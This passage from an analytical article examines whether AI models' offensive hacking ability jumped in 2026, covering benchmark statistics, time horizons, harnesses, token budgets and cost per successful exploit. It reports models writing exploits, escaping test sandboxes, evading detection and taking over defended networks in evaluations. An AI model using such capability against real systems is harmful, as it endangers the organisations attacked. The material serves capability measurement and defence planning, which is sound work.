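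Lee and Brumley think the weaker models lacked the necessary reasoning. Those models' failed runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit, so more turns might not have helped. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 vulnerabilities, up from 13, but it escaped the sandbox on only one, down from two.

However, each rung is itself pass or fail. Escaping the sandbox may take many smaller steps that the benchmark does not score, in which case *p*^*n* applies within the rung and small differences multiply there too. The benchmark also included no model with ability between that of Mythos Preview and the others. Such a model might have escaped the sandbox on five or ten vulnerabilities, which would have made the jump look more gradual.

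### What a zero can show

A score of zero puts a limit on a model's success rate, and the limit depends on the number of attempts. Setting the chance of *n* straight failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Five failures with no successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, ten with up to 26%, and 41 with up to 7%. For larger numbers of attempts (*n*), this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

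Opus 4.6's zero on The Last Ones is thus much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were in fact equally good, and that three of their 20 runs were bound to succeed. The chance that all three would belong to Mythos Preview is

(10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.11

Statisticians normally want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out luck. The six-step gap in average progress is better evidence than the completions that Mythos Preview was the stronger model.

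The ExploitBench result is much less likely to be due to chance. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 vulnerabilities where Opus 4.7 did not, and the reverse never happened. If each of those 18 had been equally likely to favour either model, the chance of all 18 favouring Mythos Preview would be 1 in 262,144. Even so, Opus 4.7 could have a success rate of a few per cent on vulnerabilities like these and still fail on all 41.

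On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which puts its true success rate above 76% at 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if it had made only three attempts, chance would produce a difference this large between equally capable models only once in 364 cases. The gap between the two models is real, but the test gives no partial credit, so we can't tell from it whether Sol was close to succeeding.

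### The debate on emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued over sudden gains in arithmetic and exam questions. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems, but the score jumped at 13 billion.

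Their best example may be a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the original form of this test even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault. PaLM, a later and larger model from Google, succeeded without the suggested design change. Anyone who had extended the smaller models' flat scores, or blamed the design, would have wrongly predicted that PaLM would fail too.

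Wei and colleagues recognised that all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual gains look sudden. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an answer rather than get a long chain of steps right.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring was the main cause of the reported jumps in ability. It assumed that the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters. If an answer is *L* tokens long and every token must be right, accuracy is that chance to the power *L*. The same arithmetic applies to a chain of attack steps. The paper acknowledged that tokens aren't really independent, but its curves matched the reported jumps well.

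Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, and the jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the original scoring but used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, so the earlier zeros had come partly from tests that were too short. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also created "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

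Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care about exact success. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for a close answer like 37. A smoother measure would be valuable if it let researchers predict when exact success would arrive, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that any did. Some abilities, such as converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, also jumped under scoring that gave partial credit.

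Later work has supported parts of both positions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula would not count this as emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. Scores on two sets of exam questions began to rise only after prediction error fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained under two continuous measures.

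Chance in training may also matter. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used to train them. Their scores on an addition task fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. The average over many such models could rise smoothly even if each model either learned the skill or didn't.

These studies mostly compared models of similar design at different sizes or stages of training. Hacking tests compare models from different companies, trained differently and released months apart, often with undisclosed sizes. A jump from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview could come from a larger model, different training or both.

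*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, says a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes to the scoring, the subset of tasks and the prompt, and if researchers can identify a mechanism inside the model. The apparent threshold on The Last Ones fails the first condition, because counting steps shows gradual improvement instead. The threshold on ExploitBench meets more of the conditions. It survives partial credit, Mythos Preview's successes covered several kinds of vulnerability, and coaching did not remove its lead. But the benchmark doesn't measure what happens inside the models, so it can't show whether Mythos Preview has a new skill or is more reliable at old ones.

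### When a threshold in outcomes matters

For a company under attack, the result can change suddenly even if the model's ability improves gradually. An intruder who stops one step short of the customer database gets none of its data. Google pays its V8 exploit reward for the first working exploit and nothing for an almost complete one. Wei's point about exact answers applies at least as strongly to hacking as to arithmetic.

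A higher success rate per step also reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. Under the simple formula, an attacker whose model succeeds at 90% of steps needs an average of 29 attempts to complete a 32-step attack, or about $2,900 per success at $100 per attempt. At 99% per step, the cost drops to about $140. The difference may be greater on a monitored network, because a security team has about 29 chances to notice the attacker with the 90% model and only one or two to notice the attacker with the 99% model.

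Gradual improvement can give some warning. On The Last Ones, models were completing half the steps before any of them completed the attack. Partial progress was a poorer guide on ExploitBench, where several models gained control inside the sandbox on ten or more vulnerabilities but almost never escaped it.

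## Did hacking ability jump in 2026, and in which skills?

To judge whether hacking ability jumped in 2026, researchers need to know how fast it was rising before, which requires a measure that applies to models from several years. They have used time horizons and an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

### How to calculate a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks, and other groups adapted it to hacking. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long each successful attempt takes. A task's length is the geometric mean of those times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success rate from task length.

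One way to write such a curve, with *t* as the length of the task and *h* as the model's 50% time horizon, is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

A model has a 50% success rate on tasks of length *h*, and *β* describes how steeply that rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* / 4^(1/*β*). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if *β* is 1, and one hour if *β* is 2.

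A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate applies to tasks of that length as a group, not to each task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

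The method works only if the model fails often enough on the longer tasks. If a model succeeds at everything, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200. When METR added its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### How fast time horizons have grown

The AI Security Institute applies the method to short, self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The institute focuses on the 80% horizon. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

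In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

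It is hard to tell how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were, because the tasks had become too easy. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and also on the sixth after the institute lifted its token limit.

That limit was 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what the institute allows on its cyber ranges. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. The limit also keeps old and new models comparable. But newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so it probably hides some of the recent progress.

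Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured the 50% horizon on 291 tasks with help from ten professional security experts. It found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Those two models were already above both Lyptus trend lines, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter by Jack Clark. The rise above the earlier trend therefore seems to have begun in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview.

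For software tasks, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about six and a half months. AISI used METR's data to calculate the doubling time since late 2024, and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it.

| Estimate | Type of task | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
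| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to late 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR | Software | Since 2019 | 6.4 months | 3.6 times |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

All three groups find faster improvement when they look only at recent models. Models seem to have improved at hacking about as fast as at software work in general, which suggests that much of the gain came from getting better at long technical tasks of any kind.

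The growth rates are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), the forerunner of the Lyptus study, put the best models of June 2025 at a 50% horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. At that rate the horizon would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus measured about three hours. Most of the tenfold difference probably comes from the methods. Peters gave each model a single attempt and relied heavily on AI to estimate how long people would need. Peters acknowledged that the choice of human times might explain why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

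If an evaluator's time estimates are all too low by the same factor, every horizon shrinks by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. For instance, if experts overestimate the long tasks most, recent progress will look faster than it was. The institute's data may have this problem, because it includes few human timings for its six longest tasks.

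### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index that gives each model a single score, using a version of the method behind its general index of AI ability. It then drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

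"Seven months ahead" means that, at the earlier pace, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's score seven months later. The interval is wide, running from 3 months, which would be no greater than GPT-5.5's lead, to 13 months, which would mean Mythos Preview had skipped a year of progress.

The collection includes puzzles, exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges, but only one test designed for defensive work. Epoch AI decided what counted as a perfect score on each. On ExploitGym, for example, the benchmark's creators thought only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities could lead to arbitrary code execution, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Setting the perfect score anywhere from 50% up gave similar results.

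Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the institute's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench, the smart-contract test. ExploitGym and ExploitBench appeared only in May 2026, so comparing their results with the 2025 trend depends on the few models that also have scores on older tests. This is one reason for caution about the exact number of months.

### Why early comparisons were misleading

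In spring 2026 many people thought that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and the first results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) seemed to support them. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The 2.8-point gap between the top two meant little, because a few weeks earlier AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, 4.4 points above its later score.

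The comparison also used the wrong version of Mythos Preview, an early one taken from partway through the model's development. Anthropic gave a much stronger version to outside organisations on 7 April. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, so the sceptics were right about the model that evaluators had tested. The stronger version completed both of the institute's ranges in May.

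The difference was also hard to see on saturated tests, where the best models already score close to the maximum. If one model succeeds on 97% of tasks and another on 99%, the second has three times the odds of success, but on a benchmark of 40 tasks, the size of the widely used Cybench, it would be expected to solve less than one additional task. Mistakes in a benchmark can also put the highest achievable score below 100%. In CyberGym, a large benchmark, about 5% of the vulnerabilities have descriptions too vague for a model to know which flaw to attack.

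By July, many hacking tests had become too easy for AI. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, the company's AI agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He thought the tests covered only the "bare bones fundamentals" and were far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

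### Writing exploits

The evidence for a jump is strongest in exploit writing. Epoch AI said Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement, and most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index measure exploit writing. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was the only model to achieve arbitrary code execution with the standard harness.

OpenAI also made rapid progress. GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many ExploitGym tasks as its predecessor, GPT-5.4. In July AISI described the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as some of the largest it had observed since it began testing. Two companies with separate training programmes made these gains within weeks of each other, so they are unlikely to be due to a quirk of one model or one company's testing.

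### Finding vulnerabilities

It is much less clear that models suddenly became better at finding vulnerabilities. In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding them in source code. The closest thing was a private Anthropic test in which models look for flaws in open-source programs and try to exploit them. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved at least a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Mythos 5 80%. The models did improve, but by much less than on ExploitBench.

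Most of the other evidence comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed in the standard public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The number rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In June the organisations disclosed about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The spring totals may still rise, because organisations often publish a vulnerability some time after finding it.

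Such a surge could have happened without any improvement in the models, if organisations simply searched more. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. If a model has a 1% chance of noticing a certain flaw each time it searches the code, ten searches with that model find the flaw about 10% of the time and 300 searches find it 95% of the time. Separating skill from effort would require running an older model and a newer one on the same code with the same budget, and the disclosure counts don't include that comparison.

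The participating organisations praised Mythos Preview, but they had received free use of it, which is some reason to discount their praise. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks. That statement also covered OpenAI's models, so it isn't evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of them.

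Tests on curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, are evidence against a jump. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that turned out to be false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

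Epoch AI concludes that the earlier tools had apparently already found what Mythos Preview would have found. That may be true, but it's also possible that the code had almost no serious flaws left, in which case strong and weak tools alike would find little. Or it may have had serious flaws that every tool missed, including Mythos Preview. We can't tell which explanation is right from one project, but the curl result is evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview could find serious new flaws in any program, however well others had checked it.

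AISLE, a security startup, says that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If so, models that anyone could download could already spot flaws in code, and Anthropic's examples do not by themselves demonstrate a new skill.

However, recognising a flaw in a passage someone has already selected is easier than finding it in a real codebase, where the model also has to reject thousands of harmless passages. Suppose a program has 10,000 passages, one of which has a serious flaw, and a model recognises that flaw 90% of the time. If the model also raises false alarms on 5% of the harmless passages, it will produce about 500 false alarms, and fewer than one in 500 of its warnings will be right. If it raises false alarms on only 0.01% of the harmless passages, about half of its warnings will be right.

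AISLE's claim still matters, because a defender can run a cheap model on every passage of code at the same time. Most of the work is then checking the warnings. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview has an advantage here, since it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging how serious a flaw is. This is partly because it can write exploits, and a working exploit proves that a vulnerability is real. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also praised the low number of false alarms, as did curl's maintainers, despite four false alarms in their own results.

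A jump in exploit writing may therefore have made searches for vulnerabilities more productive even if the models had barely improved at noticing suspicious code. For a security team with limited time, 20 confirmed vulnerabilities are more useful than 20 real ones mixed with thousands of false alarms.

### The autumn models

The spring trends do not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The most detailed later evidence about separate skills is Irregular's comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its test suites, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial and open-source products, including hardware, with no planted vulnerabilities. Some challenges require finding an unknown vulnerability, and others require exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

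The last column below shows how many times higher Astra's odds of success were. This is a fairer comparison than percentage points when the starting scores differ.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 times |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 times |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 times |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | – |
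| CyScenarioBench (attacks of many stages) | 27% | 59% | 3.9 times |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% | 1.04 times |

Astra improved greatly at breaking into real products and carrying out long attacks, but hardly at all at avoiding detection. A single index of hacking ability would hide that difference. Irregular's difficulty levels are predictions and may be unreliable, since Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones.

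These results are better evidence of progress in finding vulnerabilities than the disclosure counts from the spring. Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token, so higher spending per success can't explain Astra's better results. But many challenges require both finding and exploiting a flaw, so the scores do not show how much Astra improved at each.

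CyScenarioBench allows a rough comparison over a longer period, and it shows that progress continued after the spring jump. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% in the spring, Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June, and Astra scored 59% in September. On the log-odds scale that CAISI uses, that is a gain of about 59 points in two months, then about 158 in the next three. Irregular told Epoch AI that results from different companies are comparable, but the benchmark has only ten scenarios, so the exact pace is uncertain.

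Official assessments agree that hacking ability jumped in 2026. In December the AI Security Institute described a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). OpenAI introduced a specialised security model in November and described it in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as "a major leap" in finding and fixing vulnerabilities, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. None of these statements gives a doubling time.

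Jumps in ability have become harder to measure for all kinds of technical work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's results on skills relevant to AI research in November and warned in the title that they are also "getting harder to measure".

### What "ahead of trend" can show

How far a model is ahead of the trend depends on which trend line the researcher uses. An eightfold increase in time horizon, or three doublings, would take 24 months at the institute's November 2025 rate and about 14 months at its February 2026 rate. A model that achieved it in 14 months would be about ten months ahead of the older trend but level with the newer one.

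Test conditions can matter as much as the model. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, more than Mythos Preview's estimated lead. Epoch AI's index combines tests with different token budgets, harnesses and numbers of attempts, so gaps between models may partly reflect how evaluators tested them.

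A lead at one moment also isn't enough to tell whether the pace has changed. Companies release major models only every few months, so even steady progress looks like a series of steps. If Mythos Preview had just arrived early, later models would have improved little until the old trend caught up with it, around November 2026. Astra's September scores make that unlikely. They fit either a lasting step up or a faster pace, and there are still too few autumn results to tell which.

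Being ahead of trend is also different from crossing a capability threshold. On a log-odds scale, a model exactly on trend can go from 9% to 50% success on a task, and so begin to succeed often where it used to fail repeatedly. Conversely, a model might suddenly learn to escape a browser's sandbox without improving at anything else, which would barely change an average of fifteen benchmarks. Only repeated tests of a specific task, on models of closely spaced ability, can show whether that task has a threshold.

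A software maker that had relied on the 2025 trend and planned to be ready for a model like Mythos Preview by November 2026 would have been seven months late.

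## How much of the gap comes from tools, effort and money?

A score measures a model in a particular harness, with a particular limit on how much text it can use. Some security companies conclude that the threshold depends on the whole system, not the model. One is AISLE, the startup that had tested small models on Anthropic's showcase vulnerabilities. Writing for AISLE in April 2026, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". If so, a weaker model with good engineering around it could already do what Claude Mythos does, and a score of zero would be a poor measure of the danger.

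### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

The most striking evidence for this view is in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026). The firm gave each of 18 models control of an attacking computer, with no menu of tools and no supporting software. Its index averages two scores. One measures how well the model finds vulnerabilities in compiled programs without the source code. The other measures how far it gets in breaking into a live, defended company network, both with and without a stolen employee credential. Booz Allen used the network's logs to score the break-ins, rather than relying on the models' reports.

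| Model | Finding vulnerabilities | Carrying out the intrusion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (1st) | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 (2nd) | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (3rd) | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight (6th) | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (15th) | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Four models took full control of the network in at least one of the two conditions. Only Mythos did so without a credential.

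Booz Allen then paired Claude Sonnet with an attack harness and reported that it "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* described the harness as closing a 67-point gap, but Booz Allen's report doesn't support so exact a figure. The report describes the comparison in a single sentence and gives no score, number of runs or model version, although Sonnet 5 is the only Sonnet in the ranking. It also doesn't specify whether Mythos had a harness.

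"Rivaled" may also refer only to the intrusion. Sonnet 5 scored zero on finding vulnerabilities, so if the harness had raised its intrusion score to Mythos's 86 and changed nothing else, its index would have been 43, still below Grok-4.5's.

The published scores seem inconsistent in other ways. Booz Allen says models of every kind did almost perfectly on a planted vulnerability, but eight of the 18 scored zero on the half of the index that includes it. It also says nine frontier models all scored zero on a real vulnerability, but then says Mythos understood the same vulnerability well enough to exploit it.

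Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this result. In the press release for the report, Booz Allen (2026) also launched Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against AI attackers, and wrote, "The model is no longer the unit of risk. The system is." More customers would want such a product if simple software made ordinary models dangerous. The Sonnet result may still be right, but readers can't rely on it much without the missing numbers.

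By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, and three had reached what the firm calls the autonomous frontier capability, again without supporting software. The new leader, Claude Opus 5, took full control in every attempt, with and without a credential. Newer models could therefore do without a harness what Sonnet had reportedly needed one to do. A harness may make an ability available a few months earlier, which matters a good deal to defenders who have little time to prepare.

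### What a harness adds in other tests

Better-documented comparisons mostly show smaller effects. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tested different harnesses with the same model on 33 hacking puzzles. The best single harness solved 15, four harnesses solved 17 between them, and a set-up that shared findings among the harnesses solved 19. The four-puzzle gain from the best single harness to the shared set-up could be luck.

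Two companies report larger gains from their own software, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. On finding one type of web vulnerability, Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. In Graphistry's test, Claude Opus running in the company's own harness solved 35 of 59 puzzles, and GLM-5.2 solved 28. Neither test shows how much of the gain came from the harness, because the model changed too.

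How agents work together can matter more than which harness a single agent uses. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities. Agents that shared information found 266, nearly 13 times as many, while using about four times as many tokens.

There are more coding tests, but their results differ on how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a rise from 45.9% to 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 when only the harness changed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks and found that the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The harness did affect how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens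 per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. The three models evidently differed little in ability, so the test can't show whether a harness could lift a weak model to the level of a much stronger one.

How much tools, effort and money matter in hacking seems to depend on the skill. SANS, a security training organisation, points to an April 2026 study in which a mid-tier open-weight model in a purpose-built harness found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in Chrome. Those finds are valuable, but without a test of a stronger model in the same harness, it is unclear how much the model mattered. Custom harnesses have helped much less with exploit writing. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 had only one more success with OpenAI's own harness than with the standard one, in which Mythos Preview had 18.

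Fort's results fit this division. In one of AISLE's tests, all eight models recognised a serious vulnerability when given the relevant piece of code. A reader then pointed out that one of them also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version. AISLE ran six models on the repaired code three times each. Only one was right every time, and three were wrong every time. Fort argues that the surrounding system has to catch such errors, but it can do so only if some part of it can judge the code correctly. Fort also accepts that Mythos stands apart in the creative part of building exploits.

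### What more tokens buy

Effort has a clearer effect than the harness. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, each adding a little over five points. The next five points would take another 50 million tokens.

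On a long attack, the token limit can determine whether any model succeeds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded zero completions for every model, including Mythos Preview, and seen no threshold. AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a human expert needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

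Newer models make better use of the extra tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested five models on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still making progress at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further, as had Mythos Preview, which had completed most of the steps. On AISI's short puzzles, newer models solved harder tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens.

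Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million also lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about two hours to about 14. It made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

When old and new models get the same budget, raising it therefore tends to widen the gap between them rather than close it. But someone using a cheap model may be able to afford far more attempts.

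### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

At a success rate of *q* per try, the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

| Success rate per try | Chance of success in ten tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 30% | 97% | 9 |

Repeated attempts make an unreliable model useful but don't help one that cannot do the task. A score of zero on a short test doesn't show which kind of model was tested.

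The average cost of a success is the cost of one try divided by *q*. Suppose an expensive model costs $50 per try and succeeds half the time, while a cheap one costs $5 and succeeds 10% of the time. For $50, a buyer gets a 50% chance of success from one try with the expensive model, or a 65% chance of at least one success from ten tries with the cheap one. Each success costs $100 on average with the expensive model and $50 with the cheap one. If the cheap model succeeded only 1% of the time, each success would cost $500, five times as much as with the expensive model. A modest gain in ability can therefore make a cheap model the better buy.

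### XBOW and the mid-priced models

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, believes that this happened in 2026. It tests models inside its own system on open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. Its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report*, released in August, covers models in several price categories, including GLM-5.2, Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. These three are smaller models in the sense that they cost less to run, and only GLM-5.2 is open-weight.

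Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told CyberScoop that such models were "crossing a certain threshold". Half a year earlier, he said, an open model "would just get lost" on a long and complex task, so giving it more time was pointless. Now it could use that time to overtake a much more expensive frontier model. In the formula, *q* on these tasks had risen far enough above zero for repeated attempts to help.

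XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* reports that Grok 4.5 solved roughly 75% of the benchmark with about $1 to spend per vulnerability, against about 65% for the nearest alternatives. With a few dollars, it approached 90%. When runs were limited by steps instead of money, it eventually reached about 93%, slightly ahead of Mythos and GPT-5.5, though both did better in short runs. XBOW attributes much of the cost advantage to xAI's prices, since Grok used about as many tokens as GPT-5.5. A developer can therefore move its model across a threshold measured at a fixed budget by changing its prices.

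The result applies to tasks that the cheaper models can already solve. When several models solve around 90% of a benchmark, a stronger model can't score much higher, so the ranking depends mostly on price. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy, and nobody has shown that a cheaper model has any chance of success there that repeated attempts could increase. XBOW also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells a system that uses a range of models.

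### Mythos on live websites

XBOW also thinks Mythos Preview is better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them on live websites. This seems hard to reconcile with the model's lead on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6 on XBOW's web benchmark, where a case counts only if the system proves that the vulnerability can be used. The lead was larger with access to the source code as well, when Mythos Preview missed 55% fewer.

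The tasks differ too. On ExploitBench, the model starts with the location of the flaw and has to reason closely about how one program behaves. A live website's weakness may lie in its settings or in how two harmless components fit together, and may not be visible in the application's code. The attacker has to probe the site and interpret its responses. In Ziegler's tests, removing access to the live site hurt performance more than removing the source code, even though every vulnerability in the set was visible in the code. Losing the live site hurt Mythos Preview's performance less than other models', which again suggests that reading code is its greatest strength.

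Mythos Preview also reportedly cost five times as much as an Opus model. Ziegler found that giving a cheaper model more time could produce more accurate results for less money.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

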